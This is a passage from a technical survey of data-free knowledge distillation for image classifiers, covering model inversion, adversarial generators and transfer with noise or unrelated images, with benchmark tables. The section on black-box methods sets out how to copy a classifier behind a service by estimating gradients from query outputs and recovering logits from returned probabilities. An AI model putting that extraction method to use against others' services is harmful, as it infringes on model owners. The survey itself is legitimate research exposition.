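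The last addition, adaptive DeepInversion, uses the student in the search by adding a penalty of α₄ · (1 − JS). JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when teacher and student give the same probabilities and grows as they differ. The penalty is therefore largest for images on which the student already matches its teacher, and the search moves toward images that the teacher recognizes and the student does not. Yin and colleagues made a new batch after every 50 training steps, so the images reflected what the student had learned so far. The generator-based methods of the same period also search for images on which teacher and student disagree. In Wang's experiments, an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 scored 93.8%, about half a point more than the adaptive student.

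DeepInversion also worked on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes and much larger pictures. The teacher was a ResNet-50 with 77.26% accuracy, and the student had the same architecture with new random weights. After 90 epochs on 140,000 synthesized images, the student reached 68.0%. Training on real ImageNet pictures gave 76.1%, and training on 127,000 photographs of everyday scenes from a separate dataset, MS COCO, gave 72.3%. Longer training and blended pairs of images raised the result with synthesized images to 73.8%, which is strong for a student trained without photographs. Where MS COCO is available, though, it takes less work to obtain than synthesized images and is probably a better transfer set.

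### Slow synthesis and repetitive images

Yin and colleagues estimated that generating 215,000 ImageNet-sized images would take 2,800 GPU-hours, or about 47 seconds per image. Starting at half the resolution and enlarging the images partway through reduced this to roughly four seconds per image. *Up to 100× Faster Data-free Knowledge Distillation* (2021) reduced the time further by reusing the many features that images from one domain share. It trains a synthesizer to learn those features, then quickly adapts it to each new batch instead of starting every image from scratch.

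Repetition was harder to fix. DeepInversion's images of a class tended to have similar colors and backgrounds, such as green for grass. Yin and colleagues suspected that the teacher retains only what it needs to tell classes apart, and that starting every image from the same noise distribution also contributes. In *Contrastive Model Inversion for Data-Free Knowledge Distillation*, Fang, Song and colleagues (2021) attributed the repetition to the objective, which doesn't reward variety, so the search can keep finding the same solution.

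To address this, they keep a bank of finished images and require each new one to be distinguishable from them. A small extra network maps images to vectors. The loss pulls together the vectors of a whole image and a crop of it, and pushes apart those of different images. A generator, reinitialized for each batch, produces the pixels. The objective still includes the batch-normalization term.

On CIFAR-10 with a small student, this gave 90.01%, against 83.04% for adaptive DeepInversion and 91.12% for ordinary training. On CIFAR-100, a ResNet-18 reached 77.04%, against 61.32% with adaptive DeepInversion and 77.10% with ordinary training. Variety explained only part of the improvement. In the small-student experiment, removing the contrastive loss lowered accuracy to 85.97%, and replacing the generator with direct pixel updates lowered it to 83.65%. Fang and colleagues thought that a generator's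 shared weights regularize the pixels, and that updating pixels directly works badly with cropping because only the pixels inside the crop change. *Towards Effective Data-Free Knowledge Distillation via Diverse Diffusion Augmentation* (2024) combined a similar contrastive loss with a diffusion model that varies the inverted images.

### Teachers without batch normalization

DeepInversion loses its most valuable term when the teacher has no batch-normalization layers or the experimenter can't read them. The methods of Nayak and colleagues and of Wang still work, since they need only the fully connected weights and the gradients. CAKE, the method introduced in *Deep Classifier Mimicry without Data Access* (Braun, Mundt and Kersting, 2024), can run the teacher forward and obtain the gradient at the input without looking at weights or internal activations, and it needs nothing else from the teacher.

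They began by asking which inputs a student needs. In a toy problem with two classes arranged as interlocking crescents, images made to maximize the teacher's confidence ended up far from the boundary between the classes. A student trained on them drew a nearly straight boundary, which was wrong for the real data. CAKE therefore makes inputs in pairs with different intended classes and adds a penalty

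‖T(xᵢ) − T(xⱼ)‖²

on the difference between their logits. Each input's class term pulls it to its own side while the penalty pulls the pair together, so they settle near the boundary. Noise in the updates spreads the pairs along it, since otherwise they might all gather at one spot.

With a ResNet-34 teacher on CIFAR-10, the class term alone produced a student with 15.6% accuracy. Adding the pair penalty raised this to 39.7%, a distillation term to 42.5%, and a smoothness term like DeepDream's to 71.0%. The
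smoothness term, which reflects only that neighboring pixels in pictures tend to be alike, thus added 28.5 points, compared with 24.1 for the pair penalty, which uses the teacher's decision boundary. In the final comparison, CAKE's student reached 78.9% and the teacher 91.8%. The student was well behind DeepInversion's, which had been trained using the teacher's stored statistics. On MNIST, CAKE's student reached 98.4%.

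CAKE still needs gradients, which black-box access does not include. *ZOPGA-KD* (2026) removes this requirement too. It keeps the two stages of Nayak and colleagues, synthesis and then training, but uses only the teacher's logits. It is a zeroth-order method, so it estimates from the outputs which way to change the pixels. This makes inversion possible with black-box access if the outputs include full scores.

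### Vision transformers, 2024–2026

Vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them as a sequence, have replaced convolutional networks in many uses. They normalize each input separately and store no running statistics, so DeepInversion can use only its older loss terms. Synthesis is also slow. Heo and Choi (2025), in *Patch Rebirth*, report that synthesizing 128 images from DeiT-Base, a mid-sized transformer, took about an hour on one high-end GPU, or 28 seconds per image. The first ImageNet runs in 2019 took a similar time per image.

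Most of each image seems to contribute little. Hu, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Model Inversion*, compared the patches that receive the most attention from the transformer with the remaining background patches. The high-attention patches lowered the classification loss from 10.78 to 0.12, while the background patches lowered it only to 10.69. The background stays close to its initial noise because changing it barely lowers the loss. *Provable Sparse Inversion and Token Relabel Enhanced One-shot Federated Learning with ViTs* (2026) likewise describes these unconstrained regions as filling with high-frequency noise.

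Hu and colleagues made synthesis 2.6 to 3.8 times faster by discarding the background patches, about 77% of the total, as it ran. They argued that discarding them also helps the student.

| Transformer (teacher and student) | Data | Teacher | Student, full images | Student, sparse images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | CIFAR-10 | 90.23% | 69.51% | 90.08% |
| DeiT-Tiny | CIFAR-100 | 71.66% | 70.32% | 70.48% |
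| DeiT-Base | CIFAR-10 | 95.36% | 90.02% | 95.10% |
| DeiT-Base | CIFAR-100 | 79.41% | 74.88% | 74.53% |

The benefit is large for CIFAR-10 and absent for CIFAR-100, and the most striking figure comes from a run in which training on full images failed to converge. Heo and Choi dispute the claim. In their tests, the choice of patches hardly mattered as long as the chosen ones stayed in the optimization to the end. Students trained on high-attention, low-attention and random patches all scored between 92.5% and 92.8% on CIFAR-10. Patches that looked empty halfway through the optimization later developed recognizable parts of the object. Their method detaches the most informative patches at intervals, saves them as a finished image, and continues with the rest. It is up to ten times as fast as full inversion, with similar accuracy in most tests.

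These scores can't be compared with the ones from 2019, because the students in both papers started as transformers already trained on ImageNet. Hu and colleagues trained only a final layer on top. The students in Heo and Choi's patch comparison got above 92% from just 32 synthesized images, so they must already have had most of the relevant features. Where teacher and student were the same size, they had apparently also started as the same pretrained network. By contrast, Braun and colleagues distilled a small transformer that scored 73.2% on CIFAR-10 into a smaller one that scored 53.8%.

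In an experiment similar to the one with the student that had never seen a 3, Heo and Choi trained students only on images synthesized for the class "airplane". With their method, the student did reasonably well on all ten CIFAR-10 classes, while students given images from full inversion or from Hu and colleagues' method did not. If all three students started alike, pretraining can't explain the difference. The soft labels are a likelier explanation. The teacher was almost certain about nearly every image from the other two methods, but its confidence in Heo and Choi's images varied widely, much as it does with real photographs, so their labels carried more information about the other nine classes.

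*Direct Ascent Synthesis* (2025) generates varied, recognizable images from models such as CLIP, which learned to match images with captions. *Inverting Neural Networks* (2026) inverts a network one block at a time. Its transformer tests include DINOv3-Base, but fine-tuned on a task no harder than recognizing handwritten digits. *IDeaL* (2026) distills several teachers at once without inversion, using procedurally generated images, partly because synthesizing images from a teacher often requires class labels or other information that may not be available.

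### Unreal pictures of real features

How closely an image resembles the training data is a poor guide to how useful it is for distillation. Lopes and colleagues made their rebuilt digits look more like real ones by switching off the same units throughout each batch, but the student's accuracy fell slightly, from 76.38% to 76.23%. A student trained on CAKE's samples learned to recognize digits even though the samples don't visibly resemble them.

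The activations that the images produce inside the teacher matter much more. Yin and colleagues generated images with a ResNet-50 and tested them on other networks trained on ImageNet. A ResNet-18 assigned the intended class to 94.4% of DeepInversion's images, and a VGG-11 to 80.1%. For DeepDream's images the figures were 28.0% and 6.7%, although the ResNet-50 had classified all of them as intended. Evidently, DeepInversion's images contain features that independently trained networks also use, whereas DeepDream's mostly reflect quirks of the ResNet-50.

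Thousands of gradient steps through the teacher put those features into the images, whereas a list of random numbers isn't optimized to activate a language model's features for owls. Plain noise is the closer comparison to such a list, and with it Wang's ResNet-18 reached only 19.49% on CIFAR-10, compared with 93.31% with synthesized images.

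## Generators trained to find where student and teacher disagree, from 2019

Model inversion solves a new optimization problem for every batch of images. In 2019 several groups instead trained a generator, which can turn random vectors into as many images as training requires. Two of these groups trained theirs to find images on which the student's output still differed from the teacher's, rather than images that suited the teacher.

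### A generator judged by the teacher alone

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Data-Free Learning of Student Networks*, adapted the generative adversarial network, in which a generator produces images while a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. Without real images there is nothing to train a discriminator on. Their method, DAFL, uses the teacher in its place and keeps the teacher's weights fixed. A classifier's output doesn't indicate whether an image is real, so Chen and colleagues considered how a classifier typically responds to its own training images and trained the generator to produce the same responses. For a batch of n images and K classes, the generator minimizes L₁ + αL₂ + βL₃, where

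- L₁ = −(1/n) Σᵢ log maxₖ Tₖ(xᵢ) is small when the teacher gives nearly all the probability to one class, whichever it is;
- L₂ = −(1/n) Σᵢ ‖f(xᵢ)‖₁ is small when the images produce strong activations f in the layer before the teacher's last one;
- L₃ = (1/K) Σₖ p̄ₖ log p̄ₖ is small when the teacher's average output p̄ over the batch is spread evenly over the classes.

Suppose there are two classes and two images, and the teacher is 99% sure of the first class for both. L₁ is almost zero, as intended, but L₃, the balance term, is −0.03. If the teacher were 99% sure of a different class for each image, L₁ would be the same and L₃ would fall to −0.35, its minimum. On MNIST, the balance term was essential.

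| Terms used to train the generator | Student's accuracy on MNIST |
|---|---|
| None (untrained generator) | 88.01% |
| Confident class | 78.77% |
| Strong activations | 15.95% |
| Balanced classes | 88.14% |
| Confident class and strong activations | 42.07% |
| Strong activations and balanced classes | 95.53% |
| Confident class and balanced classes | 97.25% |
| All three | 98.20% |

Without the balance term, training the generator did more harm than good, because its images were concentrated in too few classes.

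With DAFL, a ResNet-18 student reached 92.22% on CIFAR-10, while its ResNet-34 teacher scored 95.58%. The same student scored 93.92% after ordinary training and only 14.89% when distilled on random noise. DAFL took 2,000 epochs, ten times as many as ordinary training. It also wasn't entirely data-free, since Chen and colleagues chose α and β using 10,000 real digits.

The student has no influence on which images DAFL's generator makes, so the generator can keep producing one kind of image indefinitely, even after the student has learned to match the teacher on it.

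### Zero-shot knowledge transfer

Micaelli and Storkey (2019), in *Zero-shot Knowledge Transfer via Adversarial Belief Matching*, dropped all three criteria and trained the generator G and the student S on a single quantity, with opposite signs:

min_S max_G E_z [ KL( T(G(z)) ‖ S(G(z)) ) ].

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two networks' outputs on the image G(z), and E_z is the average over random vectors z. The generator's updates increase the divergence and the student's updates reduce it. Slightly simplified, the loop is:

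```
start with a trained teacher T, a random generator G and a random student S
repeat:
    draw a batch of random vectors z
    once:
        adjust G's weights to increase KL( T(G(z)) ‖ S(G(z)) )
    x = G(z)
    ten times:
        adjust S's weights to decrease KL( T(x) ‖ S(x) )
    lower the learning rates a little
```

The student gets ten updates for every generator update, so that it comes close to matching the teacher on the current batch. The next generator update has to move to different inputs to find disagreement. For CIFAR-10, Micaelli and Storkey ran 80,000 rounds with a small generator of three convolutional layers.

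A round can be traced by hand if the input is a single number x and there are two classes, A and B. The teacher's probability of B is p = 1/(1 + exp(−(x − 2))), so its decision boundary, where the two classes are equally likely, is at x = 2. The student's probability of B is q = 1/(1 + exp(−(x + b))), and b starts at 0, which puts the student's boundary at x = 0. The generator is a single adjustable number, its output x, which is currently 3.

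The slope of the divergence with respect to x is −2p(1 − p) + (q − p), which is −0.172 at x = 3. A generator update with step size 10 therefore moves x down to 1.28, between the two boundaries. The slope with respect to b is q − p, and ten student updates with step size 1 bring b to −1.86.

| | x | Teacher's probability of B | Student's probability of B | Divergence | Student's boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
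| Start | 3 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0 |
| After the generator's update | 1.28 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.47 | 0 |
| After ten student updates | 1.28 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.002 | 1.86 |

If the student had trained at x = 8 instead, ten updates would have moved its boundary by only about 0.02, because both models are already almost certain of B there. The generator's update helps because the generator then produces an input that the two models classify differently.

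This student has one parameter, so matching the teacher at one input is almost enough to match it at every input. Larger networks need many rounds. Micaelli and Storkey illustrated this with two-dimensional inputs and three classes, adjusting a set of points directly instead of training a generator. The points started far from the real data and moved mostly along the decision boundaries, where the student was most likely to be wrong. Once the student's boundaries matched the teacher's, some points left them and reached two pockets that no boundary connected to the rest. After a few steps, the student's map of the classes looked the same as the teacher's.

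### Results, and agreement near the boundaries

Micaelli and Storkey's image experiments used wide ResNets, whose names give depth and width, so WRN-40-2 has 40 layers and twice the basic width. On SVHN, a dataset of street house numbers, a WRN-16-1 student trained from a WRN-40-2 teacher without any real pictures scored 94.06%. Distillation on all 73,000 real pictures gave 95.88%. They kept the settings they had chosen on CIFAR-10, which matters because someone without data can't tune them.

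CIFAR-10 was harder. With the same two networks, the student scored 83.69%, compared with 91.04% after ordinary training and 94.73% for the teacher. A wider student, WRN-16-2, reached 89.71%, compared with 93.97% after ordinary training. Across six pairs of networks, the method did about as well as distillation on 200 real pictures per class. An extra loss term that aligned the two networks' internal activations contributed about two points, but it works only if the networks have similar structures.

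Since the generator concentrates on decision boundaries, the student should match the teacher especially well there. To test this, Micaelli and Storkey took real test images that both networks assigned to the same class i. For every other class j, they changed the image in 100 gradient steps that raised the student's probability of j, and recorded the teacher's probability of j at each step. The mean transition error is the absolute gap between the two probabilities, averaged over steps, classes and images.

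| Mean transition error | Student trained on generated images | Student distilled on real images |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.09 | 0.64 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | 0.68 |

For the student distilled on real images, changes that moved an image into class j often had no effect on the teacher's output. On SVHN this student was the more accurate of the two, so here too higher accuracy did not mean a closer match to the teacher. The comparison somewhat favors the other student, because the test images come from following gradients through the student, as did the generated images it had trained on. The steps also cross only the student's boundaries, so the measure could miss a boundary that the teacher has and the student lacks.

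### Fading gradients, runaway images and mode collapse

Training two networks against each other is unstable, partly because the generator stops learning just as the student gets good. If the student's logits are off by a small amount ε, the divergence is proportional to ε², so its gradient is proportional to ε and fades as the student improves. The gradient of the absolute error |ε| stays the same size however small ε becomes. *Data-Free Adversarial Distillation* (Fang, Song and colleagues, 2019) therefore used the mean absolute difference between the student's and teacher's outputs. Its method, DFAD, brought a ResNet-18 to 93.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

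The opposite problem arises when the student learns too slowly. The generator then drifts toward what Fang and colleagues call "abnormal" images, on which the two networks give very different outputs. The kind of image it produces also changes abruptly from one round to the next. To prevent this, they update the student five times per round and, for some tasks, replace the generator's objective L with log(1 + L). This slows the generator by dividing its gradient by 1 + L, so at a disagreement of 9 the gradient is a tenth of its usual size.

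Mode collapse, in which a generator produces nearly the same image from every random vector, is a well-known problem in adversarial networks. Fang and colleagues argued that their method corrects it automatically, because the student quickly learns to match the teacher on a repeated image and the generator then has to produce something else to make them disagree. Micaelli and Storkey's results are consistent with this, since adding a loss term for variety only lowered their student's accuracy.

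On ImageNet, however, with its thousand classes, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2021) encountered mode collapse. In *Dual Discriminator Adversarial Distillation for Data-free Model Compression*, they trained ten generators, each responsible for 100 classes, and judged the images with two discriminators. The first is the teacher alone, with a penalty on batch-normalization statistics like DeepInversion's. The second combines the teacher and student and, as before, rewards images on which the two disagree. According to *Learning to Retain while Acquiring* (2023), a method for reducing the numerical precision of networks had already combined such a penalty with a disagreement objective.

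| ResNet-34 teacher, ResNet-18 student | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 95.54% | 73.27% |
| Student, ordinary training | 95.12% | 69.64% |
| Student, DFAD | 93.30% | 20.63% |
| Student, dual discriminators | 94.81% | 59.84% |

The improvement on ImageNet is very large, but the ten generators and the second discriminator were introduced at the same time, so these figures don't show how much each contributed. The gain on CIFAR-10, where multiple generators aren't mentioned, is 1.5 points.

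### Forgetting, and replay as a remedy

A student that trains only on the generator's newest images can lose what it learned from earlier ones. In *Robust and Resource-Efficient Data-Free Knowledge Distillation by Generative Pseudo Replay*, Binici, Aggarwal and colleagues (2022) reran DFAD on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs and found that the student's accuracy peaked at the eighth epoch and then declined. Papers usually report the peak, but finding it requires testing the student on real images after each epoch, which someone without data can't do.

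The remedy is to replay old images alongside new ones. Contrastive inversion keeps every image it has made, and an earlier method by Binici's group keeps a fixed-size selection. Binici and colleagues instead trained a second generator, a variational autoencoder, to reproduce the images from all earlier rounds. They also trained it on its own outputs so that it wouldn't forget those images.

Binici and colleagues' first version failed because its autoencoder learned only to reproduce each image's pixels as closely as possible. The teacher's average confidence was 72% on the newly generated images, but only 14% on the autoencoder's reproductions. A little random noise also changed the predicted class of synthetic images much more often than that of real ones. The student evidently learns from fine pixel patterns that a visually similar copy can lose. Binici and colleagues solved the problem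 by also requiring each copy to produce activations similar to the original's in the teacher's last layers.

They then compared the methods by accuracy at the best epoch and by average accuracy over all epochs, which is the expected accuracy if training stops at an arbitrary time.

| | Memory for replay (CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100) | CIFAR-10, average | CIFAR-10, peak | CIFAR-100, average | CIFAR-100, peak |
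|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on real data | – | 89.0% | 95.2% | 71.3% | 77.1% |
| DAFL | none | 62.6% | 92.0% | 52.5% | 74.5% |
| DFAD | none | 86.1% | 93.3% | 54.9% | 67.7% |
| Contrastive inversion | 250 / 500 MB | 82.4% | 94.8% | 55.2% | 77.0% |
| Fixed-size memory | 20 / 20 MB | 83.3% | 92.4% | 64.4% | 75.4% |
| Replay generator | 2.1 / 2.1 MB | 87.4% | 94.1% | 70.2% | 77.1% |

The average is also low for methods that only learn slowly, which is how Binici and colleagues explain the low figures for contrastive inversion. Even so, the replay generator came within two points of real data on both averages. In tests on MNIST, adding it to DFAD also stopped the decline.

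### Estimating gradients from differences in output

All these methods run gradients back through the teacher, which requires white-box access. Training the student doesn't require it, because the teacher's output on a given image is just a fixed target. Only the generator's update does. By the chain rule, that update is the product of two factors,

∂L/∂θ = (∂L/∂x) · (∂x/∂θ),

where L is the disagreement, x the image and θ the generator's weights. The second factor involves only the generator, which the experimenter owns. Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi (2020), in *MAZE*, saw that it is therefore enough to estimate the first factor, which has 3,072 components for a CIFAR-10 image, whereas a generator can have millions of weights.

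Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Free Model Extraction*, estimate it in the same way, by forward differences. They move the image a tiny distance ε in each of m random directions u₁, …, u_m and measure how the disagreement changes:

∂L/∂x ≈ (1/m) Σᵢ d · [L(x + εuᵢ) − L(x)]/ε · uᵢ,

where d is the number of components. For example, if a step of 0.001 along u raises the disagreement from 0.4000 to 0.4002, the slope in that direction is 0.2 and the estimate points along u. Had the disagreement fallen, the estimate would point the opposite way.

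Truong and colleagues estimated the gradient using just one direction per image. One direction out of 3,072 gives a poor estimate of the true gradient, but following it still increases the disagreement, and this was enough to train the student. When they reversed the estimate at random half the time, the student never exceeded 20% accuracy on CIFAR-10. More directions gave better estimates but used more queries overall. Reaching 85% accuracy took 10 million queries with one direction and 20 million with ten.

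They also needed logits, whereas a commercial service typically returns probabilities. The logarithm of each probability equals the logit minus the same constant for every class. In the networks they tested, the logits for an image averaged almost exactly zero, so subtracting the mean log-probability from each log-probability recovers the logits. Skipping this correction lowered the final accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 88.1% to 73.2%.

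| | Queries | Teacher | Student, absolute error | Student, Kullback–Leibler divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 2 million | 96.2% | 95.2% | 84.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 million | 95.5% | 88.1% | 76.7% |

The last two columns are good evidence that the choice of loss matters, since only the loss changed. With 30 million queries, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose to 89.9%. Twenty million queries is 400 for every picture in the CIFAR-10 training set, and that total excludes the queries used to find good settings.

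Kariyappa and colleagues had reported that MAZE produced students with 91% to 99% of their teachers' accuracy on four datasets, including CIFAR-10. Truong and colleagues could not reproduce the CIFAR-10 result. Their best attempt reached 45.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 91.1% on SVHN, and Kariyappa and colleagues declined to share their code. Kariyappa and colleagues also reported that a variant of MAZE that starts with about 100 real training examples needed between 2 and 24 times fewer queries.

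### Black-box results from 2025 and 2026

*ZOPGA-KD*, from 2026, uses the same kind of gradient estimate but no generator or measure of disagreement. It starts each image as a smooth color gradient and adjusts the pixels to raise the teacher's probability for a chosen class, stopping when the probability reaches 99.9% or after 2,000 steps. Each step tries eight random directions, drawn as 4-by-4 patterns and enlarged to the size of the image. For color images, the method switches to 8-by-8 patterns once the teacher is at least 50% confident. The student then trains on randomly distorted versions of the finished images, with a new teacher query for each version.

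| Images made for CIFAR-10 | Confidence required | Queries to make them | Accuracy of ResNet-18 student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 60% | 15.7 million | 82.45% |
| 40,000 | 99.9% | 36.1 million | 87.97% |
| 200,000 | 99.9% | 161.4 million | 91.32% |

Training the student adds 200 queries per image, bringing the middle row's total to about 44 million. Truong and colleagues reached about the same accuracy with 20 million, also with a ResNet-34 teacher and a ResNet-18 student. *ZOPGA-KD* does not compare its results with generator-based methods, and its accuracies are from the best epoch on the real test set. Its advantage is clearer over an earlier generator-free method that uses only hard labels. With an AlexNet teacher, *ZOPGA-KD*, which uses the full scores, reached 78.41% after 200 million queries, while the earlier method reached 59.46% after at least 4.4 billion.

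These results are surprising because *ZOPGA-KD* has essentially the same objective as the DeepInversion experiment in which images made only to be classified correctly left a ResNet-18 student at 13.61% accuracy. The most likely explanation is that its coarse search directions keep the images smooth, much as a smoothness penalty would, and that the distortions add variety. The method shifts each training image, sometimes flips it, and applies four operations drawn from a list of seventeen, including blurring, rotation and color inversion.

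Other methods save queries by relying less on the teacher to create the images. *ZOPGA-KD* describes IDEAL, a generator-based method from 2022, as training its generator on the student's responses, which requires no teacher queries. *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025) takes its images from a diffusion model, queries the teacher once for each, and sets a limit of 5,000 queries for CIFAR-10. But the diffusion model has already been trained on many pictures, so its images are much closer to real data than those from a generator that starts with random weights.

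### Inputs need not look like the data

The images these generators produce are meaningless to people. Micaelli and Storkey's generator produced coarse textures at first and mostly high-frequency patterns after about a tenth of training. On these images, the teacher gave its preferred class an average probability of about 0.8, while the student's average was about 0.3. Fang and colleagues' images for CIFAR-10 were also unrecognizable, yet their student came within about two points of the teacher's accuracy.

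Micaelli and Storkey argued that a search for disagreement tends to move toward the denser decision boundaries nearer to real images, rather than stay among images that look like nothing in particular, where disagreements may have no bearing on real pictures. Almost all possible images are of this kind, but the teacher's output on them is so uniform that a student can match it easily. For example, several CIFAR-10 networks they tested classified most images of pure noise as birds or frogs. This uniformity would also explain why noise teaches a CIFAR-10 student so little.

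They conceded that some of the generator's images are adversarial examples, which differ only slightly in their pixels but which the teacher assigns to different classes. They didn't regard this as a defect, because Ilyas and colleagues had shown in 2019 that a classifier trained only on the features behind such examples can still classify real pictures well.

Training a generator to find disagreement does not always work better. In Binici and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-100, DAFL, which trains its generator without the student, reached a peak accuracy of 74.5%, against 67.7% for DFAD. A generator's images can also be useful to a student other than the one it trained against. Fang and colleagues tested this on CamVid, a dataset of road scenes in which a network labels every pixel and is scored by how well its labeled regions overlap with the correct ones. The student that trained alongside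 the generator scored 0.535, the same as a student distilled on the real pictures. A new student trained on the finished generator's images scored 0.460.

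## Noise and unrelated images used as they are, 2019–2022

If a transfer set doesn't have to look like the training data, there may be no need to synthesize one. Noise is easy to generate, unrelated photographs are easy to download, and the teacher can give each image a soft label in one forward pass. Several groups tried using such images directly, with very uneven results. Students trained on plain noise could learn to recognize digits, but they learned almost nothing about photographs of animals and vehicles.

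### Blind distillation

The name "blind distillation" comes from *Learning from a Teacher using Unlabeled Data* (Menghani and Ravi, 2019), which trained students without any images from the teacher's dataset. Menghani and Ravi expected the students to learn anyway, because a teacher's output also reflects how unfamiliar images resemble its classes. A dog-breed classifier has no class for an arctic wolf, but it will probably rate husky as likelier than poodle, and a student can learn something about huskies from that. The procedure is ordinary distillation at temperature 1 on a dataset from another source, with any labels ignored.

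| Teacher's task | Student's training images | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 99.5% | 96.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 84.73% | 79.5% |
| Caltech-256 (256 kinds of object) | OpenImages (varied scenes) | 68.2% | 64.0% |
| ImageNet | OpenImages | 72.0% | 59.5% |

The first row is the most surprising because clothing and digits have nothing obvious in common. The datasets in the other pairs are more alike. CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 share no classes, but both contain the same kind of small photograph, and the roughly 20,000 classes in OpenImages probably include many of Caltech-256's objects.

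The digit result also depended on the architecture. Both networks in the first row were convolutional. A small fully connected student of the same teacher reached only 68.6%, but 98.16% after fine-tuning on real digits. The student could represent the task well enough, so the clothing pictures must have left much of its behavior on digits undetermined.

Kulkarni, Patil and Karande (2017), in *Knowledge distillation using unlabeled mismatched images*, had already compared several kinds of images. With a convolutional teacher that classified digits, their best student scored 98.1% when trained on grayscale CIFAR-10 photographs and 84.5% when trained on noise. With a CIFAR-10 teacher and 5,000 images, student accuracy was 12.5% with noise, 22.8% with simple shapes, 37.1% with textures and 42.9% with TinyImageNet, a reduced, 200-class version of ImageNet.

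They attributed this to the early layers of convolutional networks, which detect edges and blobs that are common in photographs and rare in noise. A unit in a fully connected network receives input from the whole image and can respond to noise too. In their tests, noise worked nearly as well as photographs for fully connected networks. Papamakarios's noise-trained student, which reached 92%, was also fully connected.

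### Where noise falls among the teacher's classes

In their study of arbitrary transfer sets, Nayak and colleagues examined how a teacher classifies unrelated images. Their teacher, an AlexNet (an early convolutional network) trained on CIFAR-10, classified 49,971 of 50,000 uniform noise images as frogs and assigned none to six of the ten classes. It classified 50,000 images of house numbers less unevenly, with 27,073 as cats and 23 as frogs. A student trained on a set dominated by one class learns very little about the boundaries between the other classes.

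Noise images probably get similar classifications because they differ in every pixel but hardly at all in their averages. If each pixel is uniform between 0 and 1, the average over an 8-by-8 patch has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of only 0.036. A network that combines information over larger and larger patches therefore computes much the same thing from every noise image. The digit teacher's classifications were less concentrated. It classified nearly half of its 60,000 noise images as 8s but assigned at least 233 to each digit.

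Nayak and colleagues' remedy is to limit how many images each class can contribute. For at most N images and C classes, it works as follows:

```
cap = N / C, rounded down
for each available dataset:
    while some class is below the cap and images remain:
        remove a random image x from the dataset
        k = the class the teacher finds most probable for x
        if class k is below the cap: keep x
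        otherwise: discard x
    stop if every class has reached the cap
train the student to match the teacher's soft labels on the kept images
```

With house-number images and a cap of 5,000 per class, the procedure keeps 5,000 of the images the teacher labels "cat" and all 23 it labels "frog", then fills the remaining places with images from TinyImageNet. The class "automobile" still gets only 2,493 images, because the teacher assigns too few images to it across the two datasets. Selection takes one teacher query per image and no gradients.

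Noise images can be generated without limit, but finding enough for the rare classes can take a very long time. A class that receives none of 50,000 noise images probably receives fewer than 3 in 50,000 overall. At that rate, collecting 5,000 examples of the class from plain noise would take more than 80 million queries.

Each cell in the table of Nayak and colleagues' results gives the student's accuracy first without and then with augmentation (scaling, rotating and flipping the images and adding noise). Clevr consists of computer-drawn scenes of simple solids, and Mid-Air consists of computer-generated drone footage.

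| Transfer set | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 2.09 / 3.30% | 14.38 / 47.50% | 33.49 / 38.37% | 81.62 / 89.01% |
| Noise, balanced | 5.40 / 18.20% | 31.30 / 67.40% | 70.15 / 74.33% | 92.88 / 95.76% |
| Clevr | 5.24 / 17.45% | 36.58 / 72.35% | 46.63 / 72.68% | 93.68 / 97.11% |
| Clevr and Mid-Air, balanced | 8.79 / 22.28% | 47.18 / 75.76% | 66.44 / 83.38% | 96.14 / 98.53% |
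| House numbers | 17.56 / 40.59% | 40.46 / 72.33% | 80.93 / 83.85% | 97.78 / 98.81% |
| House numbers and TinyImageNet, balanced | 45.23 / 67.18% | 64.90 / 79.19% | 81.56 / 84.75% | 98.75 / 98.96% |
| *Student distilled on the training data* | *69.65%* | *81.78%* | *89.66%* | *99.25%* |
| *The teacher itself* | *79.05%* | *83.03%* | *90.84%* | *99.34%* |

Distillation with unrelated photographs, balanced and augmented, came within three percentage points of the accuracy reached with the real training data on both CIFAR tasks. With a ResNet-34 teacher and a ResNet-18 student, it gave 92.92% on CIFAR-10, slightly more than the 92.22% from DAFL, which needs a generator. The photographs came from TinyImageNet, which may contain a few of CIFAR-10's classes, but the overlap made little difference. When Nayak and colleagues replaced them with CIFAR-100 images from non-overlapping classes, accuracy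 was 79.13%, and even a mix of house numbers and celebrity faces gave 75.87%.

With plain noise on CIFAR-10, augmentation helped more than balancing did. Nayak and colleagues think augmentation mainly benefits the classes with few images. It may also make the noise look more like a picture, since enlarging noise produces patches of similar color.

### How much balance contributes

To test coverage directly, they held the transfer set at about 10,000 images and changed only the number of classes the images came from.

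| Classes present | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real CIFAR-10 images | 19.56% | 34.50% | 46.08% | 58.94% | 71.24% |
| Unrelated images, sorted by the teacher's prediction | 23.36% | 26.51% | 32.08% | 39.06% | 44.42% |

A student that predicted only two of the ten classes could score at most 20%, so the student in the first column of real images seems to have learned almost nothing usable about the other eight. When Hinton and colleagues used only 7s and 8s in their digit experiment, correcting the biases recovered most of the missing classes, so a similar correction might have helped here.

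The main results overstate the effect of balance, because balancing the house numbers also replaced many of them with better images. In a separate comparison without augmentation, Nayak and colleagues balanced the house numbers using different sources. This raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 40.46% to 46.77% with noise, 49.65% with Mid-Air and 64.90% with TinyImageNet. TinyImageNet alone gave 66.94% unbalanced and 70.58% balanced. Balance itself therefore seems to add about four to six points here, and most of the remaining gain comes from the photographs.

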